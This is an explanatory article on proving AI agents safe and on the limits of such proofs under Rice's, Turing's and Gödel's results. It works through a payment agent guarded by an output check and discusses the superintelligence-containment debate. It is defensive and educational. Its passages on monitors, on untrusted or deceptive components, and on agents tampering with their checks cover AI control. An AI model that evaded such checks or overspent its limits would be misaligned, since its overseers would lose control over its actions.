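# Formal proofs about AI agent behaviour and the limits set by Gödel's and Chaitin's incompleteness theorems

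## Agents, specifications and formal proofs

An AI agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and acts in them, for example by sending a message, steering a vehicle or transferring money. Testing shows how the program behaved in the cases developers tried. A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought of, so some researchers want proofs for agents whose mistakes would be serious.

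Results from twentieth-century logic limit what can be proved about an agent's behaviour. Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice showed that no single procedure answers every question about what programs will do. Kurt Gödel and Gregory Chaitin showed that if a set of true axioms can be listed by a program and is strong enough for arithmetic, there are true statements it cannot prove. Whether these theorems rule out proving an AI system safe, as people often claim, depends on the statement to be proved, the agent and the assumptions.

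### Agents as programs

Mathematical models of agents usually represent only their inputs and outputs. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe an agent as a function that takes the history of everything observed so far and returns an action. They focus at first on "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". While the agent is still computing, the function returns the action of doing nothing. They describe the environment as a set of states, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines which part of the state the agent observes. Running the agent in the environment produces a history.

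A thermostat is an agent in this sense, and it needs only the latest temperature reading. An agent that pays invoices needs more of the history, because what it may pay now depends on what it has already paid.

The function is an abstract object, like an endless table with a row for every possible history. The program is a finite text that produces the entries. Different programs can produce the same table, and some tables have no program at all. Russell and Subramanian add the practical restriction that an action has to arrive on time. A personal computer could in principle find the best chess move by searching the game to the end, but it would run out of time long before it finished. Proofs are useful because a requirement on behaviour concerns the whole endless table, and a proof about the finite program can show whether the table meets it.

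Many current agents rely on large language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) handles this by letting the function return a probability for each action instead of a single action. Randomness makes it only a little harder to prove that something never happens, because the proof treats the random draws as further inputs and covers all of them. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe language-model agents in much the same way. Their agent takes a task description and an observation history and generates a plan, which is a finite sequence of actions. Verification must then determine whether the plan satisfies a stated property.

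### Specifications, theories and proofs

A specification states precisely what an agent's behaviour must or must not be. "Be careful with the company's money" is too vague to be a specification, but "The total transferred between one midnight and the next never exceeds 1,000 units" is precise enough. Precise wording exposes choices that loose wording hides. This daily limit, for example, permits a transfer of 1,000 units at 23:59 and another 1,000 two minutes later. Forbidding that requires a different specification, which limits the total over every 24-hour period.

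Translating an informal requirement into a formal specification is a weak point in practice. In a review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Better models may well raise that figure. A mistranslation is hard to notice because the proof that follows can be correct and still be about the wrong requirement.

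A formal theory, T for short, is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a program can list and check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states that an algorithm must be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom. Peano arithmetic, a short list of principles about whole numbers, addition and multiplication, is a standard example. A theory of that strength can express statements about agents, because one can encode a program's text and each step of its run as numbers.

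A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The last statement is the one proved. A proof checker is a program that tests every line. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, defines it as a function that takes a statement and a candidate proof and returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Checking requires no insight and always ends. Suber warns in *Gödel's Proof* that having a mechanical test for whether a text is a proof does not mean having one for whether a statement has a proof, and theories of this strength usually lack the second test.

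Engineers use such checkers. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* describes how developers at Amazon's cloud-computing company modelled Cedar, their language for access rules, in the proof assistant Lean. They then proved that Cedar's components have key safety and security properties, and Lean checked the proofs.

Three more words need exact meanings, since much of the argument about provable safety turns on them.

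A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. A verifier is any procedure that examines systems and decides which to certify, and it is sound if it never certifies a system that violates its specification. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that rejects every agent is sound.

A complete verifier certifies every system that meets its specification. A verifier that approves every system is complete but useless, because it also approves systems that violate their specifications. Logicians also call a theory complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

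A family of questions is decidable if one algorithm always halts with the right yes-or-no answer to each. "Does this list of payments add up to more than 1,000?" is decidable because an algorithm can add the numbers and compare the total with 1,000. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes budget limits and bans on particular tools and destinations among the decidable checks on an agent's actions. "Will this program ever stop?" is undecidable for arbitrary programs, as Turing proved in 1936.

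In computability theory, "undecidable" applies only to families of questions. For any single yes-or-no question about a particular agent, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. It is therefore a mistake, in this sense of the word, to say of one agent that "it is undecidable whether this agent is safe". The speaker may instead mean that some theory neither proves nor refutes the claim that the agent is safe.

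### The payment agent

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills, up to 1,000 units a day. The agent has two parts. Nobody has analysed the first, which might be a language model with billions of parameters, a random-number generator, or something an attacker has taken over. It reads the history and proposes an amount, which is a non-negative whole number.

The other part is a few lines of ordinary code, an output check, which inspects each proposed action and blocks those that would break the specification. It keeps a counter of the total paid so far today and sets it to zero at midnight. When a proposal arrives, the code adds the amount to the counter. If the sum is at or below 1,000, the code pays and stores the new total. Otherwise it refuses and leaves the counter alone. A day might go like this:

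| Proposed amount | Total if paid | Decision | Total afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 400 | pay | 400 |
| 350 | 750 | pay | 750 |
| 300 | 1,050 | refuse | 750 |
| 250 | 1,000 | pay | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,001 | refuse | 1,000 |

The table shows one day. To cover every possible day, the proof uses induction. It shows that the claim holds at the start and that, whenever it holds after some number of proposals, it still holds after one more.

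At midnight the total is 0, which is below 1,000. Suppose that after some number of proposals the total is s, which is at most 1,000, and a proposal to pay a arrives. The code checks whether s + a is at most 1,000. If it is, the agent pays, and the new total, s + a, is within the cap. If it isn't, the agent refuses, and the total stays at s, which was already within the cap. So the cap holds after every proposal, however many arrive that day.

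This proof does not depend on how the component chose the amount, so it still holds if the company retrains the model, replaces it, or discovers that its outputs have been deceptive all along. AWS sells a service that controls agents in this way. It intercepts the agent's actions outside the agent's code, so that, according to AWS, enforcement stays reliable "regardless of how the agent is implemented". AWS also says the approach is worthwhile only if reasoning about the rules is easier than reasoning about the agent's behaviour, which is clearly the case for a spending cap.

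AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes an example that closely resembles the payment agent. Its rule forbids a transfer if the total over the last five minutes, including the current request, reaches 3,000. If each transfer is 1,000, the rule allows two and blocks the third. The payment agent's rule, with its cap set at 3,000, would allow the third because it permits totals equal to the cap, so proving something about one rule does not prove it about the other.

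The short proof also depends on two premises that are easy to overlook. The first is that amounts are not negative. With the counter at 1,000, a proposal of −500 would pass the check and lower the counter to 500, and the component could then send out another 500. The second is that the program handles proposals one at a time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a case in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together and all pass a cap of $5,000, because the rule counts only completed transfers. If the rule counts requests instead, it blocks the third transfer.

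A single counter must also keep the running total. The totals in AWS's *Temporal policies* each cover one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, so a caller who opens a new session starts again from zero.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents in which language-model agents overran their budgets, and presents a cap that blocks any model call whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget. Khan describes the central check as proved "trivially", by one line of arithmetic. Most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions, including that the numbers do not overflow, that the estimate is never below the true cost, and that the provider reports its charges truthfully. The second assumption fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden text that the limit on output length does not restrict.

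Programmers can turn some of these premises into code and prove them as well, for instance by making the program refuse negative amounts. Others, such as the bank sending exactly what the program orders, concern the world outside the program, and a proof covers only a model of that world. The specification also permits some unwanted behaviour. An agent stays within the cap if it refuses every bill, or if it sends 1,000 units a day to a fraudster.

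### Three questions about provability

"Can anyone prove that an AI agent is safe?" runs together three questions whose answers differ.

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can judge all agents. For any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always halt with the right verdict on whether it has that property. The proof about the payment agent doesn't contradict the theorem, because it concerns one program that somebody wrote with the cap in mind.

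Peano arithmetic is more than strong enough to prove that the agent keeps to the payment cap. Gödel's theorems imply that for every sound theory of this strength, there are true statements it cannot prove, including some about particular programs, but they do not show that a given true statement about a given agent is one of them.

A computer could search all the proofs in T, shortest first, and would eventually find the required proof if one existed, but the search may take too long to be useful. Even a decidable question can be impractical to settle. An agent with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible memory states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. An algorithm that inspects them one by one would always reach the right verdict in principle, but no computer could ever finish running it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static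 and Dynamic*, distinguishes undecidability from intractability, treating the safety of one fixed finite system as decidable but, in the worst case, intractable.

The answers matter most to those who cite the theorems against provable safety and those who propose to build agents around proofs. In the first group, Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify a highly general AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably", but allows that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment. In the second, *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes letting a powerful AI search for the proof, so that people need to understand only the specification and a checker of perhaps a few hundred lines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adds a model of the world, and its guarantee holds relative to that model. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British government-funded programme that runs to the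 end of 2027, Ammann keeps the same division of labour and expects human scrutiny to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions.

Some authors accept the theorems and propose ways to work within their limits. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) hold that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model meets a non-trivial standard for its outputs. They conclude that designers should build a guarantee of meeting the standard into the architecture from the start. Hasan argues that no fixed verifier can certify everything that complies with a policy, and recommends attaching a proof to each output.

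Researchers who prove impossibility results and those who build provable agents contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. The impossibility results are strongest against a general method for judging every possible agent, which the builders do not need. They need theories that can prove the right statements about the agents they choose to build, and proofs that are feasible to find. It is still disputed whether agents chosen for their provability can also be the capable ones. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) grants that formal verification has been fruitful for restricted classes of programs, but denies that such restrictions could be of any use against a superintelligence.

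## Why no procedure can check every agent

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which a given program will do, and no algorithm can solve it in every case. Most proofs that a universal checker for AI agents is impossible show that such a checker would also solve the halting problem.

### The halting problem

Suppose a procedure H takes the text of any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether the program would eventually stop on that input. A programmer could then use H inside another program, q. When q receives the text of a program p, it uses H to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. If H reports that p would stop, q enters an endless loop. If H reports that p would run forever, q stops at once.

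When q runs on its own text, it stops if H reported that it would run forever, and it runs forever if H reported that it would stop. H is wrong in either case. Apart from H, q is a few lines of ordinary code, so the assumption that H exists must be false.

For each candidate procedure, the argument produces a program on which that procedure fails. A better procedure might handle that program correctly, but it would fail on another program built from its own code. The proof does not imply that there is a program nobody can ever understand.

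Textbooks usually credit this argument to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the paper doesn't contain it. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential version in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and one of the questions he proved undecidable was whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. This problem is equivalent to the halting problem, since a procedure for either would yield a procedure for the other. Turing's version is arguably more natural for agents, because a company wants its payment agent to keep running and cares whether it will ever issue a forbidden order.

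### Rice's theorem

Take any program M and any input x. They need have nothing to do with payments. From their texts one can mechanically write the text of an agent, A, with two instructions:

1. Run M on x, and pay nothing in the meantime.
2. If M stops, transfer 1,001 units.

Suppose agent A is instructed to run program M on input x and then break its cap of 1,000 units a day. A reaches the second instruction only if M stops, so it keeps to the cap exactly when M runs forever. Anyone with a checker that gave the right verdict on every agent could solve the halting problem by writing A for the given M and x, submitting it and reversing the answer. Since no procedure solves the halting problem, no such checker exists.

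Rejecting A because its text contains an order for 1,001 units would be wrong whenever M runs forever, since A would then never carry out the order.

Arguments of this form are called reductions. Rice published a general version in 1953, which covers almost any property of what programs compute. Let P be such a property, which some programs have and others lack. Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input has P. (If it lacks P, the same argument works with "has P" and "lacks P" exchanged.) Let G be a program that lacks P. Given M and x, we can write a new program that runs M on x, ignores the result, and then runs G on its own input. If M stops, the new program computes the same function as G and therefore lacks P. If M runs forever, the new program never produces an output, like the endless loop, and therefore has P. A checker for P could then tell us whether M stops on x, which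 would again solve the halting problem.

The proof depends on four conditions, and dropping any one of them lets some questions escape.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | Something that escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property is semantic: it depends only on what the program computes | The new program must count the same as G, although its text is different | "Is the program shorter than 100 lines?" |
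| The property is non-trivial: some programs have it and some lack it | Otherwise there is no G to choose | "Does the program compute some function or other?" |
| The checker must handle arbitrary programs | M can be any program at all | "Does this one agent keep to the cap?" |
| The checker always answers, and always correctly | Otherwise it would not solve the halting problem | A checker that sometimes replies "don't know" |

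Restricting the checker to a smaller family of programs does not help if the family still contains an agent like A for every M and x.

None of these conditions involves danger or intelligence. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the function that adds 1 to a number as its worked example. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program computes that function, yet programmers write programs that add 1 and prove them correct. Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out proving that a particular AI system is safe.

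Rice's theorem concerns functions from one input to one output, whereas an agent exchanges many inputs and outputs with its surroundings. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to agents by treating the task and all random draws as a single input, and the whole history as a single output. Jilk's *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) had already applied it to agents by describing rules of conduct as a set of permitted histories. Jilk assumes that the rules forbid something but always leave the agent at least one permitted action. No general procedure can then decide whether an agent always follows them. The payment cap meets both assumptions, because it forbids some payments and refusing a payment never breaks it.

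### The argument about superintelligence

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors published in 2021. They imagine a function, Harm, that takes a program and its input and returns whether running the program would harm humans. Their proof uses the same construction as the agent A. It builds a program that simulates another machine and then calls a harmful routine, so it causes harm exactly when the simulated machine stops. Therefore, no algorithm can compute Harm for every program and input.

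However, the theorem is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be only one of them. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence could simulate a universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program), that its input would be the state of the world, and that it would have at least one harmful operation available. From this they conclude that containment is incomputable. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim than the theorem.

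Hamkins and Nenu explain that halting is undecidable even for one fixed machine if that machine is universal, because a universal machine halts on an encoded program exactly when that program would halt. A developer who wrote every line of a universal agent would still have no algorithm for predicting what it will do on every possible input.

However, keeping an agent within limits doesn't always require predicting what it will do. Suppose the component that proposes payments is a universal machine, so it can run M and then propose a transfer of 1,001 units. Nobody has a general method for predicting whether it will make that proposal, but if it does, the output check blocks it and the cap still holds.

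The same method works on the program in the 2021 proof. Because the proof assumes that the simulated machine does no harm by itself, a monitor could let the simulation run for any length of time and block the harmful routine when the program calls it. The theorem rules out a procedure that correctly predicts the whole run before allowing it to begin, which is a much more demanding requirement. The monitor still needs a way to recognise the harmful operation. Recognising a payment above a limit takes one addition and one comparison, but nobody knows how to write the test for "harm humans".

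Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered the paper within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. People can still prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The response also disputes the assumption about universal machines, arguing that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. It adds that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to compute for reasons.

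The comparison with Pythagoras is sound, but the design advice is less practical now that agents routinely write and run new code. The advice is also stricter than necessary, because the payment cap still holds when a component can run any code. CSER describes the unintended consequences of complex systems as a great potential source of risk, and doesn't promise that these systems will be predictable in practice.

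Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate methods make progress on undecidable problems, but conclude that anyone judging whether machines are harmful must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is true only if refusing a harmless machine counts as an error. If a verifier certifies an agent only when it has found a valid proof, in a sound theory, that the agent is harmless, its only errors are refusals of harmless agents. Such a verifier is sound but not complete.

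They reject restricted classes of programs, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. The payment agent shows that general computing power alone does not rule out a proof. A better reason for pessimism is that work on epidemics may require specifications much harder to check than a spending limit.

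### Traits that depend on how a program works

Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that many of the qualities people want in an AI are not semantic and that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to them.

Fox calls any set of programs a trait. A trait is semantic if, whenever it contains a program, it also contains every other program that computes the same function; otherwise it is syntactic. Fox's central theorem is that every non-trivial semantic trait is undecidable. This is Rice's theorem restated for sets of programs, and Fox derives it from the original in a few lines. The new terms are useful for traits that combine what a program does with how it does it.

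Speed is the main example of a syntactic trait. Useless loops can slow any program down without changing its answers, so if a trait limits running time, one program can have it while a slower program that computes the same function does not. Fox conjectures that intelligence and morality both involve such limits. A chatbot that needed a year for each reply would hardly count as intelligent, and a self-driving bus that is still computing its decision when it goes over a cliff has not acted morally. Fox gives a separate argument for containment. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give an innocent answer. Someone watching the memory could read the secret, even though the output does not reveal it.

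Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot show these traits to be undecidable, and that the 2021 paper was wrong to apply it to intelligence. But Fox agrees that containment is undecidable under the paper's definition, which requires only that the outputs be harmless, because that is a semantic property.

A trait can be undecidable even when Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, as Fox also shows. One example is having a given number of internal states and stopping on every input. This trait is syntactic, because other machines compute the same function with more states. But a procedure that could test for it with any given number could also determine whether an arbitrary machine always stops, by counting the machine's states and running the test with that number.

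Fox adds a criterion for proving some syntactic traits undecidable. A program is fully included in a trait if the trait contains it and every program equivalent to it. A trait is undecidable if it contains some fully included programs and at least one, but only finitely many, programs that are not fully included. One example is the set of all agents that keep to the cap, plus one named agent that breaks it. Correcting a checker's answer for that one agent would turn a checker for this set into a checker for the cap, which Rice's theorem rules out.

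Fox suggests using this criterion to find out whether traits such as morality are undecidable. But it can never apply to a trait that limits running time, because every program has equivalents that exceed the limit, so no program is fully included in the trait. If Fox's conjectures about speed are right, the criterion does not apply to the traits he wants to know about.

A small change to the agent A settles one such case. The new agent runs one step of M each time a bill arrives. It refuses the bill unless M has just stopped, in which case it transfers 1,001 units. This agent answers every request promptly, and over an endless series of bills it breaks the cap if and only if M stops. Rice's theorem as Fox states it does not cover the trait "keeps to the cap and always answers promptly", because the trait includes a deadline. The trait is still undecidable if the agent's memory can grow without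 limit, since deciding it would solve the halting problem.

Fox's distinction is more useful in the other direction, because a developer can pick a syntactic trait that is easy to recognise and guarantees the semantic one. "Every payment order passes through this output check" is a fact about how a program is built. A simple tool can confirm it for programs written in a suitable form, and every program that has this trait keeps to the cap. Many harmless programs fail the test, and a developer has to accept this to have a test at all. Some programming languages work on this principle. An answer on the forum LessWrong, under *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source*, points out that Idris and Coq have automatic checks that accept only programs certain to stop.

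### Programs written together with their proofs

The usual reply to Rice's theorem is that developers choose their programs. Another LessWrong post, *Design, Implement and Verify*, uses this point to explain why the theorem doesn't rule out all useful software, as it at first seems to. Programmers work out why a program will behave correctly while they are writing it, and the proof records those reasons, so they don't have to start with an arbitrary program and prove that it does what they want.

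The reply succeeds for designed programs, because a developer needs a proof about only one program. A proof can also cover the enormous family of payment agents that share the same output check but have any component whatever behind it, including components that nobody could analyse. Every member keeps to the cap, so the property is trivial within this family and Rice's second condition is not met. An inspector only has to confirm that the check is in place and that no payment can bypass it.

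Developers may be unable to prove how a program will behave even if they wrote it themselves. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, and prints another digit whenever it finds a new pair. Its author would understand every line, but the program prints digits forever only if there are infinitely many twin primes, which was an open question when Hamkins and Nenu wrote. The developer therefore has to choose a program whose good behaviour somebody can prove.

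Agents that change are also harder to check. Jilk accepts that people can prove facts about a particular agent by hand, but notes that they must redo the proofs whenever the code changes. If the agent learns, the proof must cover how every possible history of inputs would affect what it learns. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem again to prove that, for an agent that rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

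Jilk suggests an output check, which developers can verify once and leave unchanged while the agent behind it changes. The check still needs new rules whenever the agent gains new sensors or ways of acting, and the rules must forbid the agent from tampering with it. A program must also be able to apply the rules. No program could fully apply a ban on launching any program that would ever overspend, because deciding whether an arbitrary program will overspend means solving the halting problem.

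### Trained models and open-ended environments

The reply is much weaker for a program produced by training. Developers choose a neural network's structure and the procedure that adjusts its numerical weights, but nobody chooses the individual weights for reasons that could go into a proof. *Design, Implement and Verify* concludes that trying to verify an arbitrarily complex, opaque system after it has been built is pointless.

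Rice's theorem doesn't quite support that claim. One commenter under the post points out that a large neural network is not an arbitrary program and has structure a verifier can use. Many networks perform a fixed number of operations and then stop, so the halting argument doesn't apply to them. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) separates two cases. Certifying behaviour on all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which signals pass through the layers once, so it probably takes impractically long in the worst case. It is undecidable for systems that can run any program.

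An agent built around a language model can fall under the undecidable case if it can execute code and its memory can grow. Someone could instruct it to run M on x and transfer 1,001 units if M stops. If the model reliably follows such instructions and nothing blocks the transfer, no algorithm can decide for every set of instructions whether the agent will keep to the cap.

A company that deploys one model with one set of instructions needs a proof about only a single agent, which Rice's theorem doesn't rule out. But the company doesn't understand the model well enough to construct that proof, because training rewards good results and not intelligible reasons for them. Fox quotes Stuart Russell as saying that if the task were to take some highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it, "we would be toast". Developers are supposed to be in a better position, since they decide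 what goes into their machines, but Fox worries that future models may be so opaque that they might as well "have descended from outer space". That opacity would result from how people choose to build AI, and a different method could change it.

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, as the proof about the payment cap does, but open-ended environments cause a different problem when the specification concerns events outside the agent. Suppose an agent does nothing except pay 1 unit a day to rent a computer, on which a customer runs M. The contract lets the computer's owner collect 1,001 units directly from the company's account if M ever stops. The agent's program is one line long and plainly keeps to its cap. But whether the company will ever lose more than 1,000 units in a day depends on M, which is outside the agent, and no algorithm can answer that question for every customer's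 program.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the undecidability results count against a general procedure that could certify alignment "across open-ended deployment conditions". He grants that these results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify, and that a developer can specify some targets exactly, for instance by limiting an agent to approved actions. He also cites the 2021 theorem as a limit on monitoring agents while they run. That limit applies to the rented computer, where the damage depends on what another program does later, but not to the payment cap, where the monitor can recognise a forbidden order by itself.

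A developer who wants a proof about the rented computer can limit the claim to the orders that the agent issues. Or the developer can assume that nobody else can withdraw money from the account, and prove the claim for environments where that holds. Without such an assumption, the claim that the company never loses more than 1,000 units a day in any environment is easily shown to be false, because M stops in some environments.

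## True statements about a single agent that a theory cannot prove

No algorithm gives the right verdict on every agent. Gödel's theorems show that in any one fixed theory, some safe agents cannot be proved safe, even by proofs written for them individually.

### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel published both of his incompleteness theorems in 1931. They apply to a consistent formal theory T that contains enough arithmetic to describe how programs run. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

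By Gödel's first theorem, T's language contains a statement that T neither proves nor refutes. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. By Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove "T is consistent", which logicians write as Con(T). Because one can encode proofs as numbers, Con(T) is a claim about whole numbers, namely that none of them encodes a T-proof of 0 = 1. The second theorem requires T to contain a little more arithmetic than the first does, and Peano arithmetic has enough for both.

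For a sound theory T, the first incompleteness theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Suppose that whenever a program M runs forever on an input x, T proves that it does. Then anyone could find out whether M stops on x by alternating between running M one step at a time and searching T's proofs for one that M never stops on x. Either M eventually stops or the search eventually finds a proof that it never does, which is correct because T is sound. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for some M and x, M runs forever on x and T does not prove it. T does not refute it either, because a sound theory refutes no true statement.

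The agent A from the proof of Rice's theorem runs M on x and transfers 1,001 units if M stops. With this M and x, A never exceeds its cap of 1,000 units a day, but T cannot prove this.

If a program stops, T can prove it, because a record of the finite run is enough for a proof. For the same reason, T can prove that an agent breaks its cap whenever it does. But T may be unable to prove that a safe agent is safe.

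*Advanced topics on Busy Beavers*, from bbchallenge, an online collaboration that studies very small programs, gives a more direct construction. Adapted to payments, it is an agent that lists T's theorems and overspends as soon as it finds a proof that it never overspends. If T contained such a proof, the agent would find it and overspend, so T would have proved something false. A sound T therefore contains no such proof, and the agent never overspends.

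### An agent that searches for contradictions

Gödel's second theorem leads to an agent whose code does not refer to itself. It counts upwards from 0, and at step k it does the following:

1. Decode k as a text and check whether the text is a T-proof of 0 = 1.
2. If it is, transfer 1,001 units. If not, pay nothing and go on to k + 1.

Call this agent the searcher. A programmer with a proof checker for T could write the whole thing quickly.

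If T is consistent, no number encodes a T-proof of 0 = 1, so the searcher never pays anything and stays within its cap.

T cannot prove this. From the searcher's code, T can easily prove that if some number k encodes a proof of 0 = 1, the searcher transfers 1,001 units at step k. So if T could prove that the searcher never transfers that much, it could also prove that no number encodes such a proof, which is Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T), so it cannot prove that the searcher keeps to its cap.

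Adding Con(T) as an axiom makes the proof very short. The searcher pays only if some k passes the test, and the axiom implies that no k does.

A company that deploys agents because T proves them safe already relies on T being sound, and a sound theory is consistent. The company therefore has as much reason to trust the searcher as to trust those agents, but a verifier that accepts only T-proofs will reject the searcher.

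If the company passed the searcher's proposed payments through the payment agent's output check, the proof about the payment cap would cover the combined system. T still could not prove that the searcher would never propose a forbidden payment.

### Adding axioms

Let T₁ be T with the extra axiom Con(T). T₁ proves that the searcher is safe, and it proves the same about the agent that looks for a proof of its own good behaviour.

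However, T₁ is also a formal theory, since a program that recognises T's axioms needs only one more line to recognise the new one. Gödel's theorems therefore apply to T₁ if it is consistent. A programmer can change the searcher to look for contradictions in T₁, and T₁ cannot prove the new agent safe. A theory T₂, which adds the axiom Con(T₁), can prove that agent safe, but T₂, if consistent, cannot prove the safety of an agent that searches for contradictions in T₂.

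Adding all of the infinite series Con(T), Con(T₁), Con(T₂) and so on at once does not help. A program can list these axioms, so the result is another formal theory with another searcher. A theory with every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would prove all of them, but no program could recognise its axioms, and nobody could check its proofs.

Each new axiom is also a new assumption. If T is sound, Con(T) is true and T₁ is sound too. But if T is consistent but not sound, adding Con(T) can produce a contradiction. For example, Peano arithmetic with the added false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, because a contradiction in it would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. This theory proves its own inconsistency, so adding the axiom that it is consistent produces a contradiction. A theory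 that contains a contradiction proves every statement, including that every agent is safe.

Set theorists often extend their theories with large-cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. These axioms usually imply that the original theory is consistent, along with much else, but the stronger theory can still be unable to settle what a particular program does. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, in February 2026 Matthew House constructed a program of only 493 states whose behaviour cannot be settled by standard set theory plus an axiom about "subtle" cardinals.

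### How often it happens

The agents described so far are contrived, since their designers wrote them to search through proofs, but there are more natural examples. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that every Goodstein sequence, which follows a simple rule for rewriting numbers, eventually reaches zero. Standard set theory proves this easily.

FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes another case, the Laver function, which takes a few lines of code to define. Its first values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. Assuming a very strong large-cardinal axiom called I3, Renrui Qi proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program for this function stops on every input, and the proof has been checked in Lean. Suppose an agent computes the next value of the function before paying each bill.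 Under the same assumption, it would eventually pay every bill, but Peano arithmetic could not prove this.

That agent would not pay its fifth bill within anyone's lifetime. Both examples depend on extraordinarily long computations, because a theory can prove that a function always produces an answer only if the function's growth stays within a limit that depends on the theory. Agents that have to act within seconds have no use for functions that exceed this limit. Some true statements about agents with deadlines are still unprovable, as the searcher shows, because it can make its checks a little at a time.

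Another approach is to ask how simple a program can be while a theory still cannot settle its behaviour. Researchers usually measure this with Turing machines, which read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. An n-state machine has n rules, each with one instruction for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. In the "busy beaver" game, which Tibor Radó invented in 1962, the goal is to find the n-state machine that runs longest among those that eventually stop when started on a blank tape (Quanta Magazine, 2025). BB(n) is the number of steps that machine takes.

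Anyone who knows BB(n) can determine whether an n-state machine stops by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. For five states, the number is 47,176,870. In 1990, Marxen and Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for exactly this many steps before stopping, and in July 2024 bbchallenge proved that no five-state machine that stops runs longer. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the proof could also be carried out in standard set theory, so that theory can settle whether any machine with up to five states stops.

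Researchers have also built ever smaller machines that standard set theory, known as ZF, cannot settle. These are some of the records on BusyBeaverWiki's list:

| Date | States | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
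| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 7,910-state machine tests a statement about graphs. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) explains that O'Rear's machine instead looks directly for a contradiction. So does the 215-state machine, which lists all the proofs in ZF and stops if it finds one of 0 = 1. It works like the searcher but makes no payment. The three smallest machines come with Rocq files that verify them. Adding the axiom of choice to ZF, as most mathematicians do, does not change which machines it can prove never stop.

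A 192-state machine from 16 November 2026 is smaller still, but it concerns New Foundations, an alternative set theory. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), it stops only if New Foundations is inconsistent. ZF can prove New Foundations consistent, so it can prove that this machine never stops. Peano arithmetic is too weak to prove that the machine never stops.

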